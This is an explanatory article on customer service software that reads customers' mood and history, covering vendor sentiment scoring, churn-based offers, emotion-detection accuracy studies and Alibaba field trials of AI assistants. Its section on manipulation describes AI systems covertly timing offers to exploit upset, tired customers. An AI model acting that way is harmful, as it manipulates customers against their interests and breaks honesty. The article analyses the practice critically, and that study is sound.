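# Customer service AI that adapts to mood and history: empathy, personalisation and manipulation

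## How customer service software reads mood and history

Companies use customer service software to receive, sort and answer customers' messages and calls. Many of these programs now also estimate how a customer feels, look up what that customer has bought, paid and complained about before, and adjust the company's response to suit. They may move the customer to a different queue, send a gentler reply, offer a discount, or connect the customer to a person instead of a machine. The industry calls this personalisation, which means changing the wording, routing, offer or price according to data about the individual customer.

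Large vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon, Zendesk and Genesys sell the software and publish the manuals that client companies use to set it up. The manuals are a good source on what a system does, because clients have to be able to follow them, but a much weaker one on whether it helps customers.

Customer service systems all work in roughly the same way. When a message or call arrives, software scores its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the words are. Another program fetches the customer's record, often with an estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. Fixed rules, or a language model (AI that generates text) following written instructions, then turn those figures into an action.

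### Scoring the message

Zendesk's software turns each customer query into a "ticket" and applies sentiment analysis to it. From the text of the first message, a model predicts one of five labels, from Very Positive to Very Negative, and gives a confidence score for the prediction. A client company can have the label updated each time the customer replies, and human service workers can correct it by hand. Cristina Fonseca, then Zendesk's vice-president of product, says in *Here's why AI is the key to more empathetic customer experience* that the cues include the type of language, capital letters, rows of exclamation marks and phrases which show that the customer has written before.

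Other vendors use numbers. Genesys, in *Understand sentiment analysis*, describes a score from -100 to +100 for the whole conversation. The score gives more weight to what the customer said towards the end, so that it reflects their mood when they left. Genesys also compares the first half of the conversation with the second. A rise of more than 55 points counts as "improving" and a fall of more than 55 as "declining". This comparison usually needs at least about six phrases from the customer. According to Microsoft's *Sentiment monitoring*, the company's contact centre product uses seven levels and looks only at the previous six customer messages. Klaviyo, in *Use Customer sentiment analysis to route and prioritize support in Helpdesk*, has a language model grade each new conversation from 0 to 10.

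The cut-offs matter as much as the scales. Webex, Cisco's contact centre product, also scores conversations from -100 to +100 but labels them negative only below -45, so it classes a fairly sour exchange at -40 as neutral.

Vendors define "negative" differently. Zendesk has tuned its model on the assumption that anyone who contacts customer service has a problem, so a missing order does not by itself make a message negative. In *Sentiment Trend Widget*, NICE counts "It's not working" as a negative cue and scores a conversation as negative when such cues outnumber the positive or neutral ones. It measures frustration separately. A polite customer with a broken router could therefore be labelled negative by one system and neutral by another, which would affect every rule that depends on the label. How often the labels match what customers feel is a separate and serious problem.

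### Words and voices

Software can analyse a phone call in two ways. One is to transcribe the speech and score the text. NICE does this, and says that tone, volume and speed don't affect the score. Genesys also scores transcripts. It warns that poor recordings lead to missing or wrong markers, and advises managers to listen to any call with many negative markers before drawing conclusions.

Software can instead measure the sound itself. CallMiner, which sells call analysis, describes acoustic measures of tempo, agitation and silence. *Sentiment Analysis Moves into Voice Interactions*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology, describes tools that use pitch, pace and intonation. It reports that sentiment software can now tell anger from grief, not just positive from negative. Identifying specific emotions in this way is called emotion recognition. EU law uses the term more narrowly,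 for inference from biometric data such as the voice.

Amazon's contact centre product lets a company combine mood and history. A single rule can use sentiment, keywords, facts about the customer and the peak loudness of the call, according to *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm. AWS notes that speech above about 70 decibels may go with "excitement or anger", so loudness alone cannot distinguish an excited customer from an angry one.

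Most people can choose polite words when they want something from a company, but keeping pitch and pace steady under stress is harder. Acoustic analysis can therefore pick up things the caller never meant to convey.

### The customer's record

The record of a customer's past contacts, purchases, complaints and payments is the interaction history. Companies use it directly, for instance in a rule that treats members of a loyalty scheme differently, and they use it to make predictions. The most important prediction here is the churn score, the estimated probability that a customer will leave within a given period. (Some vendors rescale it. Chargebee, which makes billing software for subscription businesses, runs its score from 1 to 100.)

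A company no longer needs its own statisticians to predict what its customers will do. Microsoft's *Create and manage predictions* lists ready-made models for the loss of subscribers, the loss of ordinary shoppers and customer lifetime value, which is the revenue a company can expect from one customer over the whole relationship. The models need at least twelve months of transactions or subscriptions, preferably two or three years, and in most cases at least 1,000 customer profiles. The estimate for any one customer therefore depends heavily on what many other customers did.

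Adobe's *Financial Services Use Cases* recommends that banks feed account activity, past service contacts and frequency of engagement into the churn model, and trigger a retention offer once the score passes a threshold. Frequency of engagement is an engagement signal, which measures whether a customer keeps replying, buying, subscribing or using the product. A complaint can determine who answers the customer today and, as a past service contact, later help predict whether they will still be a customer next year.

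In *The personal touch* (Cambridge Service Alliance, 2023), Jan Bluemel, Mohamed Zaki and Thomas Bohné of the University of Cambridge suggested that a chatbot, meaning software that converses directly with the customer, should match the customer's personality, because people tend to like those who resemble them. The chatbot might infer that personality from public social media posts. They acknowledged that few companies were using social media in this way. A customer asking about a late parcel would probably not expect the company to have looked at their social media posts.

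### From score to response

The simplest use of a score is routing. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* suggests responding to a negative label by assigning the ticket to a senior service worker, alerting a manager or setting a shorter deadline for the first reply. All of these bring a capable human to the customer sooner. The guide also suggests sending "an empathetic auto-reply", which changes only the wording. This is expressed empathy, meaning words that acknowledge or claim to share the customer's feeling, whatever lies behind them. Fonseca thinks a chatbot may tell customers it hears that they are upset, but should not claim to know how terrible a late package feels.

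Much of the software only advises a service worker. Microsoft's *Analyze real-time customer sentiment* describes a tool that shows the worker the customer's sentiment during the conversation and displays an alert when it falls to a level the company has chosen. Supervisors can get alerts too. For email, the worker sees a positive, neutral or negative label before drafting a reply. AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens* describes how Amazon's version can email a manager when a chat turns negative, so that the manager can join before it ends. An AWS sample rule for upset callers includes the trigger phrase "I will cancel my account". In all these cases a person sees the alert and can ignore it if it seems mistaken.

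A chatbot that replies by itself usually sends its messages without a person checking them first. The software company Intercom sells one named Fin, which client companies steer with instructions in ordinary language. One of Intercom's sample instructions tells Fin to respond gently to customers who sound upset or confused, use their first name and acknowledge the emotion before offering help. No employee reads the reply before it is sent unless the company has set Fin to consult one.

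The company also decides when Fin passes a customer to a human. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* gives examples in which negative sentiment or VIP status triggers the handover. In another example, Fin's workflow directs customers on the free plan to an online community and everyone else to a person. Intercom warns its clients against broad instructions, such as handing over whenever a customer is upset, because it says early handovers make Fin less effective and create more work for staff. That may well be right, but the advice also benefits Intercom financially, because it charges for conversations that Fin resolves, and a conversation that a human takes over doesn't count as resolved.

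The most elaborate step is choosing an offer. Pegasystems' *Pega Customer Decision Hub Foundation* (2026), a training course for a product that banks and other large companies use, describes the process. The software starts with everything the company could do for a customer at that moment, from selling a mortgage to waiving a fee. It then applies the company's rules to remove options that the customer isn't eligible for, that don't fit the moment or that would be bad for the customer. One sample rule replaces a credit card offer with a retention offer when the customer is likely to leave soon. Another stops the bank from offering a 30-year mortgage to someone deep in debt.

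For each action that survives, the software multiplies four numbers:

priority = propensity × context × value × lever

Propensity is the estimated probability that the customer will accept an offer, and the software revises it as responses come in. Context is a weight for the situation, which prioritises keeping the customer when someone calls to close an account. Value is the monetary worth of acceptance to the company. The lever is a manual adjustment, used for instance to promote mortgages in a slow quarter.

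In a simplified example that leaves out the context weight, a bank customer named Miranda has a 44% chance of accepting a waiver of her annual fee. The bank values her acceptance at $87 and has raised the priority of such offers by 25%, so the waiver scores 0.44 × 87 × 1.25 = 47.85. It ranks above a premium checking account, which is worth $492 to the bank but scores 14.61 because Miranda has only a 2.7% chance of taking it.

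This is a pleasant outcome for Miranda. Pegasystems describes the method as a balance between customer needs and business needs, but the formula includes the customer's side only as the probability that she will say yes. How much good the offer would do her affects the result only if someone at the bank has already written a rule about it.

The product can deliver the result through a website or a person. In another of the course's scenarios, a customer named Emily calls about a disputed transaction. The screen prompts the service worker to deal with the dispute first and then offer a credit card. Emily declines the card but accepts the worker's next suggestion, and both offers seem to her to be the ideas of a helpful person.

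Vendors make large claims for this software. Pegasystems promises "empathy at scale" and hundreds of millions in extra value every year. Fonseca cites Zendesk's research, in which 71% of customers believed that AI would make customer service more empathetic and 67% wanted AI that adjusts its tone to their feelings. Zendesk has a product to sell, and its figures measure what customers hope for. Experiments are needed to find out whether tailored service leaves them better off.

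### A €20 credit

In *Chatbots raring to read the room*, Prasad Ramakrishnan, an executive at the software vendor Freshworks, describes chatbots that offer discounts according to the customer's tone. Ramakrishnan suggests that tailoring discounts this way could also save companies money.

Two customers, each worth €400 a year to the same company, experience the same fault. One writes an angry message and the other a calm one. The company can give either of them a €20 credit.

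| | Angry customer | Calm customer |
|---|---|---|
| Churn score without the credit | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Churn score with the credit | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Expected revenue saved | 0.10 × €400 = €40 | 0.02 × €400 = €8 |
| Cost of the credit | €20 | €20 |
| Net gain to the company | €20 | -€12 |

If a company sets profit as the goal and lets its software use sentiment as an input, the software will pay an angry customer €20 and a calm one nothing, even if nobody at the company thinks polite customers should get less.

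Whether a customer gets a credit depends on how much it would lower their churn score, not on how angry they are. For a customer worth €400 a year, a €20 credit pays for itself only if it lowers the score by more than 0.05. A third customer, so furious that the credit would only move the score from 0.90 to 0.88, would also get nothing. Treating the original two customers alike by giving both the credit would cost €40 and save €48. The company would still gain €8, which is €12 less than the €20 it would gain by paying only the angry one.

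The scheme also works best if customers don't know about it. Once they learn that angry messages earn credits, calm customers will start writing angry messages, and the score will no longer show who is angry. The company therefore has a good commercial reason to keep quiet about the rule.

### When tailoring becomes manipulation

Is the credit manipulative? Manipulation usually means influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons, but it is hard to define precisely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions by philosophers and computer scientists and finds no consensus. It identifies four concepts on which the competing definitions depend, and these can serve as tests.

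- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. For a system that earns its reward from renewals, changing customers' minds about leaving is an obvious route. An incentive is only a warning sign, since a system may never act on it.
- **Intent.** Here the test is whether the influence belongs to a systematic pattern aimed at some objective, as opposed to a fluke. Carroll and colleagues are not attributing a mind to the software, and they insist that its designers remain responsible.
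- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it.
- **Harm.** On one definition that they discuss, an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. The trouble is deciding what would have happened otherwise, and whose idea of "better off" counts.

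Carroll and colleagues worry mostly about systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. In customer service, intent is often easier to identify because a manager has entered the rule in the software's settings.

The tests also distinguish manipulation from persuasion, coercion and deception. Influence is persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent, and coercion if they know but do not assent. Coercion leaves them with only one acceptable option. Carroll and colleagues treat deception, which creates a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. True statements can also manipulate. For example, mentioning some recent crashes may be enough to keep someone off a plane.

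Good service differs from manipulation because it helps customers with what they came for. When Zendesk's software sends an angry customer to a senior service worker, the company wants to keep the customer, who may not know that a score was involved. But the customer wanted the problem fixed and gets it fixed sooner, and nobody has tried to influence their judgement. Secrecy about the mechanism is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself make the practice manipulative.

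By these standards the €20 credit is a mixed case, because it involves both the incentive and the systematic pattern, but the angry customer receives money without conditions and is hardly worse off. The calm customer is worse off than under equal treatment, though the system has not tried to influence that customer. The credit is better described as opaque, and arguably as unfair, than as manipulative.

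The software could instead wait until the angry customer is most upset and tired, then offer the €20 in exchange for a new two-year contract that the customer would have refused the next morning. This version meets all four tests. The offer is still visible, but the reason for its timing is hidden, it relies on a weak moment, and it may cost the customer far more than €20.

Outsiders can rarely inspect what a company has told its software to maximise. Four plainer questions cover much of the same ground:

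1. What does the system read about the customer?
2. What does it change?
3. Who gains?
4. Could the customer know?

Microsoft's alerts are a fairly benign first case. The software reads the customer's recent messages and shows a warning to a worker or supervisor. Both sides gain if someone then steps in and solves the problem. What customers are told is less reassuring. Microsoft switches sentiment analysis on by default and requires its client companies to notify customers that their conversations may be "monitored, recorded, or stored", and to get consent where the law demands it. A caller who hears a notice in those words learns about the recording, but isn't told that a program is also scoring how annoyed they sound.

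## How accurately software detects a customer's emotion

The accuracy of a mood score is hard to test because companies rarely release their customers' messages, and a message doesn't come with a record of what its writer felt. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) avoided both problems in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* by staging conversations and asking the participants how they had felt.

### Staging good and bad service

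The researchers, most of them at Ghent University in Belgium, told 179 Dutch-speaking volunteers that they would be chatting with autonomous chatbots, but eight student workers typed the replies, a method known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. Each volunteer played the customer in 12 conversations about airlines, online shops, travel agencies or telecoms companies. Half of the scenarios described something going wrong and half were neutral.

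The hidden operators also saw a target mood (positive, neutral or negative) for the end of the conversation, which the volunteers did not see. They chose their own tactics for reaching it. They could apologise, explain or ask for details, or they could misunderstand the question, reply with irony or refuse to help. The researchers wanted examples of bad service because real chatbots make such mistakes and software could learn to catch them.

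Operators steered conversations to the target emotion about half the time. Among conversations long enough to analyse, 52% with a positive target ended positively, 49% with a neutral target ended neutrally and 51% with a negative target ended negatively. Operators could clearly make a conversation worse, but those who tried to leave customers happy got almost the same results as those who aimed for neutral.

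Customers also seemed to respond better to practical help than to sympathy. Gratitude made up 34.5% of the emotions in their replies to an explanation, but only 11.3% in replies to an expression of empathy. Operators chose when to express empathy, though, and may have saved it for customers who were already upset, so the difference doesn't prove that empathy works less well.

The volunteers were not typical customers. More than 83% were aged 18 to 26, none had real money at stake, and about a quarter strongly suspected or knew that a human was answering. The conversations also predate ChatGPT. However, the volunteers were told more than most customers are. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the hidden operators and the interest in their emotions, and gave them seven days to withdraw their data.

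### People disagree about the right label

The experiment produced 2,148 conversations containing 23,706 messages, of which customers wrote 10,858. Annotators labelled each customer message with one or more of ten emotions, or as neutral. Almost half were neutral. Only 7.2% showed anger and 7.6% annoyance, so the anger a company wants to detect is fairly rare.

Three annotators labelled the same 838 messages so that the researchers could measure how far they agreed. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for lucky matches:

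alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.61 on emotions and 0.58 on how positive or negative a message was. They agreed almost perfectly on gratitude (0.96), probably because people say "thank you", but scored only 0.31 on annoyance.

Customers and annotators agreed far less. After the experiment, the volunteers labelled their own messages from their first conversation, and their agreement with the annotators averaged an alpha of just 0.21. Of the messages that either the customer or an annotator marked as angry, both marked only 23%. Vocabulary probably explains some of this gap, since the volunteers had no training in the labels and an annotator might call a customer's relief "gratitude". But annotators also mostly missed the fear that volunteers reported, so even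 a careful human reader often can't tell from a chat message what the customer feels.

### What the software got right

Labat and colleagues then trained language models on the labelled conversations and tested them on messages from volunteers who were not in the training data. The models matched the annotator's label about 74% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled everything neutral would have scored 50%.

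The F1 score is more revealing. For each emotion, it combines the share of the software's labels that were correct with the share of true cases that it found, and it runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for the Dutch conversations:

| Emotion | Agreement between annotators (alpha) | Software's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.38 |
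| Disappointment | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Annoyance | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The software did best on the messages that need the least attention, and it was poor at judging severity. On a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, its F1 score for the most negative messages was only 0.07 in Dutch and 0.10 in English. Zendesk's five labels follow a similar scale, and a rule that alerted a manager only when a message was labelled "Very Negative" would have worked badly with these models.

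Forecasting emotion was harder still. A company that can tell a customer is about to get angry may have time to prevent it, so the researchers had models predict the emotion in the customer's next message from the exchange just before it. The best combinations were right 53% to 55% of the time, barely better than always guessing neutral. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model given instructions but no training examples, was right 16% of the time in Dutch and 21% in English. It guessed neutral far less often, which greatly lowered its overall score but made it better than the trained models at predicting anger. The researchers didn't test it on messages it could already see, so this result doesn't show how well large language models detect emotion.

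All these scores measure agreement with an annotator, who may be wrong about the customer. Suppose an annotator correctly judges whether the customer is upset in 80 messages out of 100, and the software agrees with the annotator on 75. If the software repeats all 20 of the annotator's mistakes, its 25 disagreements are all on messages the annotator got right, so it is correct on only 55. If it disagrees with the annotator on all 20 mistakes, it is correct on 95. The reported accuracy would be 75% in both cases. The lower figure is more worrying because software trained on annotators' labels is likely to learn their habitual mistakes too.

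Errors in detecting emotion matter less to a manager who wants to know whether callers were unhappier in March than in February, since many random errors will roughly cancel out. But when the software routes individual calls, a single error can send a customer to the wrong queue.

### Voices and accents

Tone of voice should help where words are ambiguous. In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) compared their system with others on 3,113 clips of natural speech from podcasts, using eight emotion labels. The two best systems both used a transcript as well as the sound, and each reached an average F1 score of about 0.40 across the eight emotions.

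Audio language models, which take in speech and answer questions about it in text, did worse. Without extra training, the best of the six scored 0.31, and it kept 84% of that score when given only the transcript, so it relied mostly on the words rather than the tone of voice. Software like this would tend to miss the anger of a customer who says "that's just great" in an angry voice. However, the six were fairly small open models, and the largest commercial ones may do better.

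High scores elsewhere often come from easier tests. The 2026 thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* notes that developers build and test most voice systems on controlled recordings, often of acted emotions. In the comparison by Bellver-Soler and colleagues, emotion2vec+ averaged 0.67 on 21 other collections of speech but only 0.24 on the podcasts. Its training data included material from 17 of those 21 collections. A company choosing a product should therefore ask for results on its own calls.

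Human annotators also disagree about the emotion in voices. In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) name this as one of the main difficulties. They won a competition on natural speech with a system trained partly on clips on which annotators had not agreed.

Most of the evidence on whether software makes more errors with some accents concerns speech recognition, the step that turns a call into text. These errors matter because Genesys and NICE score transcripts, so a badly transcribed complaint can get the wrong score. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports consistently worse results for non-native speakers and regional accents, in languages including English, Dutch, French and Mandarin. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic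 Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tests software that transcribes individual speech sounds and reports that the "Latino" and "Asian" accent groups had the highest error rates in one dataset. The problem may be shrinking, since two recent models in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) transcribed all the accents tested about equally well, though the voices were synthetic.

There is less evidence on emotion detection itself. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which voice systems scored higher for women than for men. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, found no significant differences between Danish and English speech, or between teenagers and adults over 55. They tested only 24 people, who acted out emotions on request, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Labat and colleagues also got nearly equal accuracy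 in Dutch and English, but their English messages were translations of the Dutch ones.

### When anger pays

If anger earns refunds, customers have a reason to fake or exaggerate it. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) models a company that uses detected emotion to decide who gets help or compensation, and whose customers know this. Surprisingly, a less accurate detector can increase total welfare in this model. An earlier version, with the full mathematics, appears in Yu's dissertation, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023).

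The company commits in advance to a simple rule:

help = β × detected anger + a fixed amount

Here β is the company's sensitivity to anger. Each customer has a natural level of anger, η, and chooses how much anger to express, x. Exaggerating takes effort, which costs the customer (x − η)² ÷ γ, where γ is the customer's skill at exaggerating. If each unit of help is worth s to the customer, the best choice is:

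x = η + sβγ ÷ 2

Customers therefore exaggerate their anger more when the stakes are higher, when the company responds more strongly to anger, and when they are better at exaggerating. A more accurate detector doesn't stop them, because it measures the anger they express rather than what they feel.

The company wants help to match a customer's natural anger, and its loss is the square of any mismatch. It can allow for exaggeration by lowering the fixed amount. But this creates what Yu calls a "rat race", in which customers have to exaggerate just to get the help that matches their natural anger, since anyone who doesn't will look calmer than they are.

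A small example with Yu's formulas shows how noise can help. Two customers have natural anger of 4 and 6. Both value each unit of help at 4 and have an exaggeration skill of 1. The noisy detector reads one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. The company chooses the sensitivity that minimises its loss.

| | Exact detector | Noisy detector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's sensitivity (β) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
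| Anger expressed | 6 and 8 | 5 and 7 | 4 and 6 |
| Average help given | 4 and 6 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 5 and 5 |
| Cost of exaggerating, per customer | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Company's loss, per customer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total loss, per customer | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |

With an exact detector, the company gives exactly the right help, but both customers have to exaggerate their anger to get it. With a noisy detector, the company trusts the reading less and responds half as strongly, so customers exaggerate half as much. Even the angrier customer is better off, because they lose help worth 2 but save effort worth 3.

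The result reverses when little is at stake. If each unit of help is worth only 1, the total loss is 0.25 with the exact detector and 0.56 with the noisy one. In the model, then, the weaker detector is only sometimes better overall, although a summary from Yu's business school, Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, has a passage headed "Weak beats strong". The company's own loss always rises with the noise, so no company would buy the weaker detector for its own benefit.

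The argument also holds only if customers know, or at least suspect, that showing anger gets them more help. If the company keeps the rule secret, as it would have good reason to do with the €20 credit, few will exaggerate and a noisy detector will just make more mistakes. The model also applies only if the company wants to match help to feeling, which is not the goal of a company that pays customers only when this stops them leaving.

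Yu assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to how angry customers are or how well they exaggerate. Yet the models that Labat and colleagues trained did especially badly on the most negative messages. Yu acknowledges that customers whom a detector consistently misreads would gain or lose unfairly. If a detector rates one accent as calmer than another, for example, adding noise won't correct that bias.

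Yu and colleagues haven't tested the model on real customers, so it's still unclear how much people exaggerate to software. The mechanism is plausible, but it is a weak case for bad detectors, because noise helps only by making the company respond less to anger, which a company could also do with an accurate detector. In the high-stakes example, an exact detector with a sensitivity of 0.2 reduces the total loss to 0.8, lower than any column in the table. The company wouldn't choose this voluntarily, since its own loss would rise from 0 to 0.64. That is why Yu wants regulators to limit how heavily companies rely on emotional data and opposes a simple ban.

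## Field experiments at Alibaba and other companies

Software that often misreads moods could still be part of a system that improves service, for instance by helping workers answer faster. Companies can test whether it does with a field experiment, a randomised trial in their real operations. Researchers have studied several such experiments in customer service, on systems from about 2020 to 2024.

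In most of these experiments, the AI suggested replies or answered customers itself, so they test AI help in general. Only one small Dutch study tested mood detection separately. Broadly, customers were slightly happier when AI helped a human agent and less happy when AI answered them directly. Neither arrangement did much to stop customers coming back with the same problem.

### Suggestions for Alibaba's service workers

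Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested an AI assistant on its Taobao marketplace from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The test involved 5,940 service workers with less than a year's experience. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, and the other 3,045 worked without it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The assistant used Alibaba's own language models, which the company had trained on past chats, order details and customer information. It showed the worker a likely diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it, and the customer saw only what the worker sent.

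Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share of one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points. But customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The data covered 2.56 million chats, including the four weeks before the test, so a change in that rate of more than about half a percentage point would probably have shown up.

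The effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of using them, Ni and colleagues in essence divided the effect of access by the rise in use that it caused, which was 22.8 percentage points:

effect of use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.18 rating points

This assumes that access to the assistant affects customers only through the suggestions workers use. The assumption seems reasonable, since workers who had the assistant but never used it showed no significant change in their ratings.

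Ni and colleagues plausibly suggest that repeat contacts didn't fall, even though ratings rose, because Alibaba's rules on what a worker may offer a customer stayed the same. The assistant could help a worker explain a refund decision faster and more clearly, but it couldn't authorise a bigger refund.

Workers also replied faster and sent more messages for each one they received. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often answered with a word or two, such as "okay". *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a Tuck School of Business article on the work of co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, describes these changes as a lighter burden on both sides. That may be right, but customers could also have written less because they felt hurried.

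The results varied between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted them into five groups by their ratings before the test. They estimate that access raised the lowest group's ratings by 0.81 points and lowered the highest group's by 0.28. The top group's customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routine. When these workers used it, they spent longer away from each chat while attending to others, and replied more slowly in its later stages. They had about as many chats open at once as top workers without the assistant, so a heavier load doesn't explain the delays.

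These figures are probably too large. By the same estimates, using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest workers' average rating from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best workers' 4.0 before the test. Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean, since workers with unusually bad scores one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually good scores tend to do worse. The lowest group's estimated gain almost equals its raw rise from 2.18 to 2.98. The model would need a separate trend for each group to remove an ordinary rebound, but the published version appears to use a single trend for all five.

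### An AI system that answered customers itself

Alibaba's second experiment went further by letting AI talk to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 workers. The data cover 680,676 chats.

Alibaba developed the system in May 2024. It read the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out the problem, asked follow-up questions and offered solutions from Alibaba's standard procedures. It could handle only routine problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the system on those chats and handled the rest themselves. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats without the system.

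On routine problems, chats in the treatment group were 16.8% shorter, but ratings were 0.41 points lower. Repeat contacts within seven days were 2.3 percentage points more common, a difference that could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the AI may have solved slightly fewer problems.

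Humans served customers with other problems in both groups, and these customers rated the treatment group 0.09 points higher. Workers in the treatment group switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the AI had taken over some of their other work. Alibaba's pay rules may also have encouraged this, since workers could earn a quality bonus on these chats but not on the routine ones. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

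Two programs monitored each AI chat. One checked whether the customer's request had moved beyond what the AI could handle, and the other looked for frustration and other negative emotions in the customer's words. Either program could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. The second program also responded to customers who doubted the identity or competence of whoever was answering, which suggests that some weren't sure whether they were talking to a person.

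To track customers' feelings during the chats, Wang and colleagues later had a separate language model score each round of messages from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative). In their instructions for scoring a customer's first message, "Payment keeps failing" is an example of a 2 and "Why is it not ready yet?" is an example of a 3, while a threat to complain scores 4 and insults score 5. The scale doesn't measure positive feelings, so delighted and indifferent customers both score 1.

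Wang and colleagues checked 500 of the round-by-round scores against labels that two research assistants had agreed on, and 87% matched. This is impressive, but the assistants worked from the same instructions and examples as the model. Nobody asked Alibaba's customers how they felt and, as in the Ghent experiment, agreement between the model and the assistants does not prove that they understood the customer.

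In one sample chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The complaint scored 2. The AI apologised, and the customer sent a screenshot of the refund. This scored 1, even though nothing had improved for the customer, since a picture contains no angry words. The AI then insisted that there was no problem with the refund, and the score rose back to 2. A human took over, found that a service fee was missing from the refund and offered to return it. The score fell to 1 and stayed there.

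### When a human took over

Humans took over about two-thirds of the AI chats that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail. To see how well this worked, the researchers compared each AI chat with one that a control worker had handled from the start, matching them on characteristics such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches.

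| What happened in the AI chat | Number of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged the customer's emotion | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 percentage points | -0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | -3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | -0.52 |
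| AI finished alone | 3,874 | -64.6% | No clear change | -0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues read the durations directly from a logarithmic model, which distorts the larger ones. An exact conversion gives about +50% for the emotional handovers and -48% for the chats that the AI finished alone.)

Humans could generally repair a technical failure. The customer waited longer but ended up about as satisfied as someone who had dealt with a human throughout. Handovers prompted by the customer's emotions went much worse. They tended to come late in the chat, after the customer had expressed a lot of negative sentiment, and the human did not restore the customer's satisfaction. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier, when customers were only moderately negative. Their customers still gave lower ratings, but may have been less likely to come back with the same problem.

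The workers' messages were about as empathetic after an emotional handover as after a technical one. A language model scored their empathy at 1.71 and 1.73 respectively on a three-point scale, where a 2 means general or stock sympathy, so neither score is high. But workers did less about the problem after an emotional handover. They sent 8.9 messages on average instead of 10.0, scored lower on offering solutions, and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 58%. Lu thinks workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.

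The table probably exaggerates the harm from emotional handovers, because Wang and colleagues could match chats only on how they began. Every customer in the emotional group had become frustrated or suspicious during the chat. The customers they were matched with began in a similar mood, but many presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would still have become angry and left bad ratings if humans had served them from the start.

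The experiment also can't show whether the emotion alarm helped, since every AI chat had one. Without it, the same customers might have been stuck with the AI for longer and ended up even angrier.

Most of the fall in ratings came from chats in which nothing obvious went wrong. When each group in the table is weighted by its number of chats, the emotional handovers account for less than a fifth of the fall, and the chats that the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds. Customers in those chats came back no more often than their matches, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as a human would have. They liked the service less but never set off the emotion alarm. A program that looks for frustration in a customer's words will miss people who are dissatisfied but don't say so.

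Language models are much better now than in August 2024, so a similar system would probably fail less often, but it's less clear whether customers would like it more.

### Suggested replies before ChatGPT

Two earlier studies tested AI suggestions for human workers, using systems that came before ChatGPT. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) covers 138 workers and 256,934 chats at a company that sells subscriptions, from December 2020 to November 2021. The company gave workers access to the AI at different times, starting in January 2021, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. The supplier did not update the AI model during the study.

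Zhang and Narayandas compared the sentiment of each customer's first and last messages. Sentiment improved by 0.46 points more with AI help than without it. In their model, a fivefold increase in a worker's time in the job is associated with a gain of about the same size.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that workers with AI replied 22% faster and sent more messages. The researchers also used language models to assess the messages and found improvements in empathy, information and solutions, with the largest in empathy. Of these studies, this one has the best evidence that AI made real service workers' messages more empathetic.

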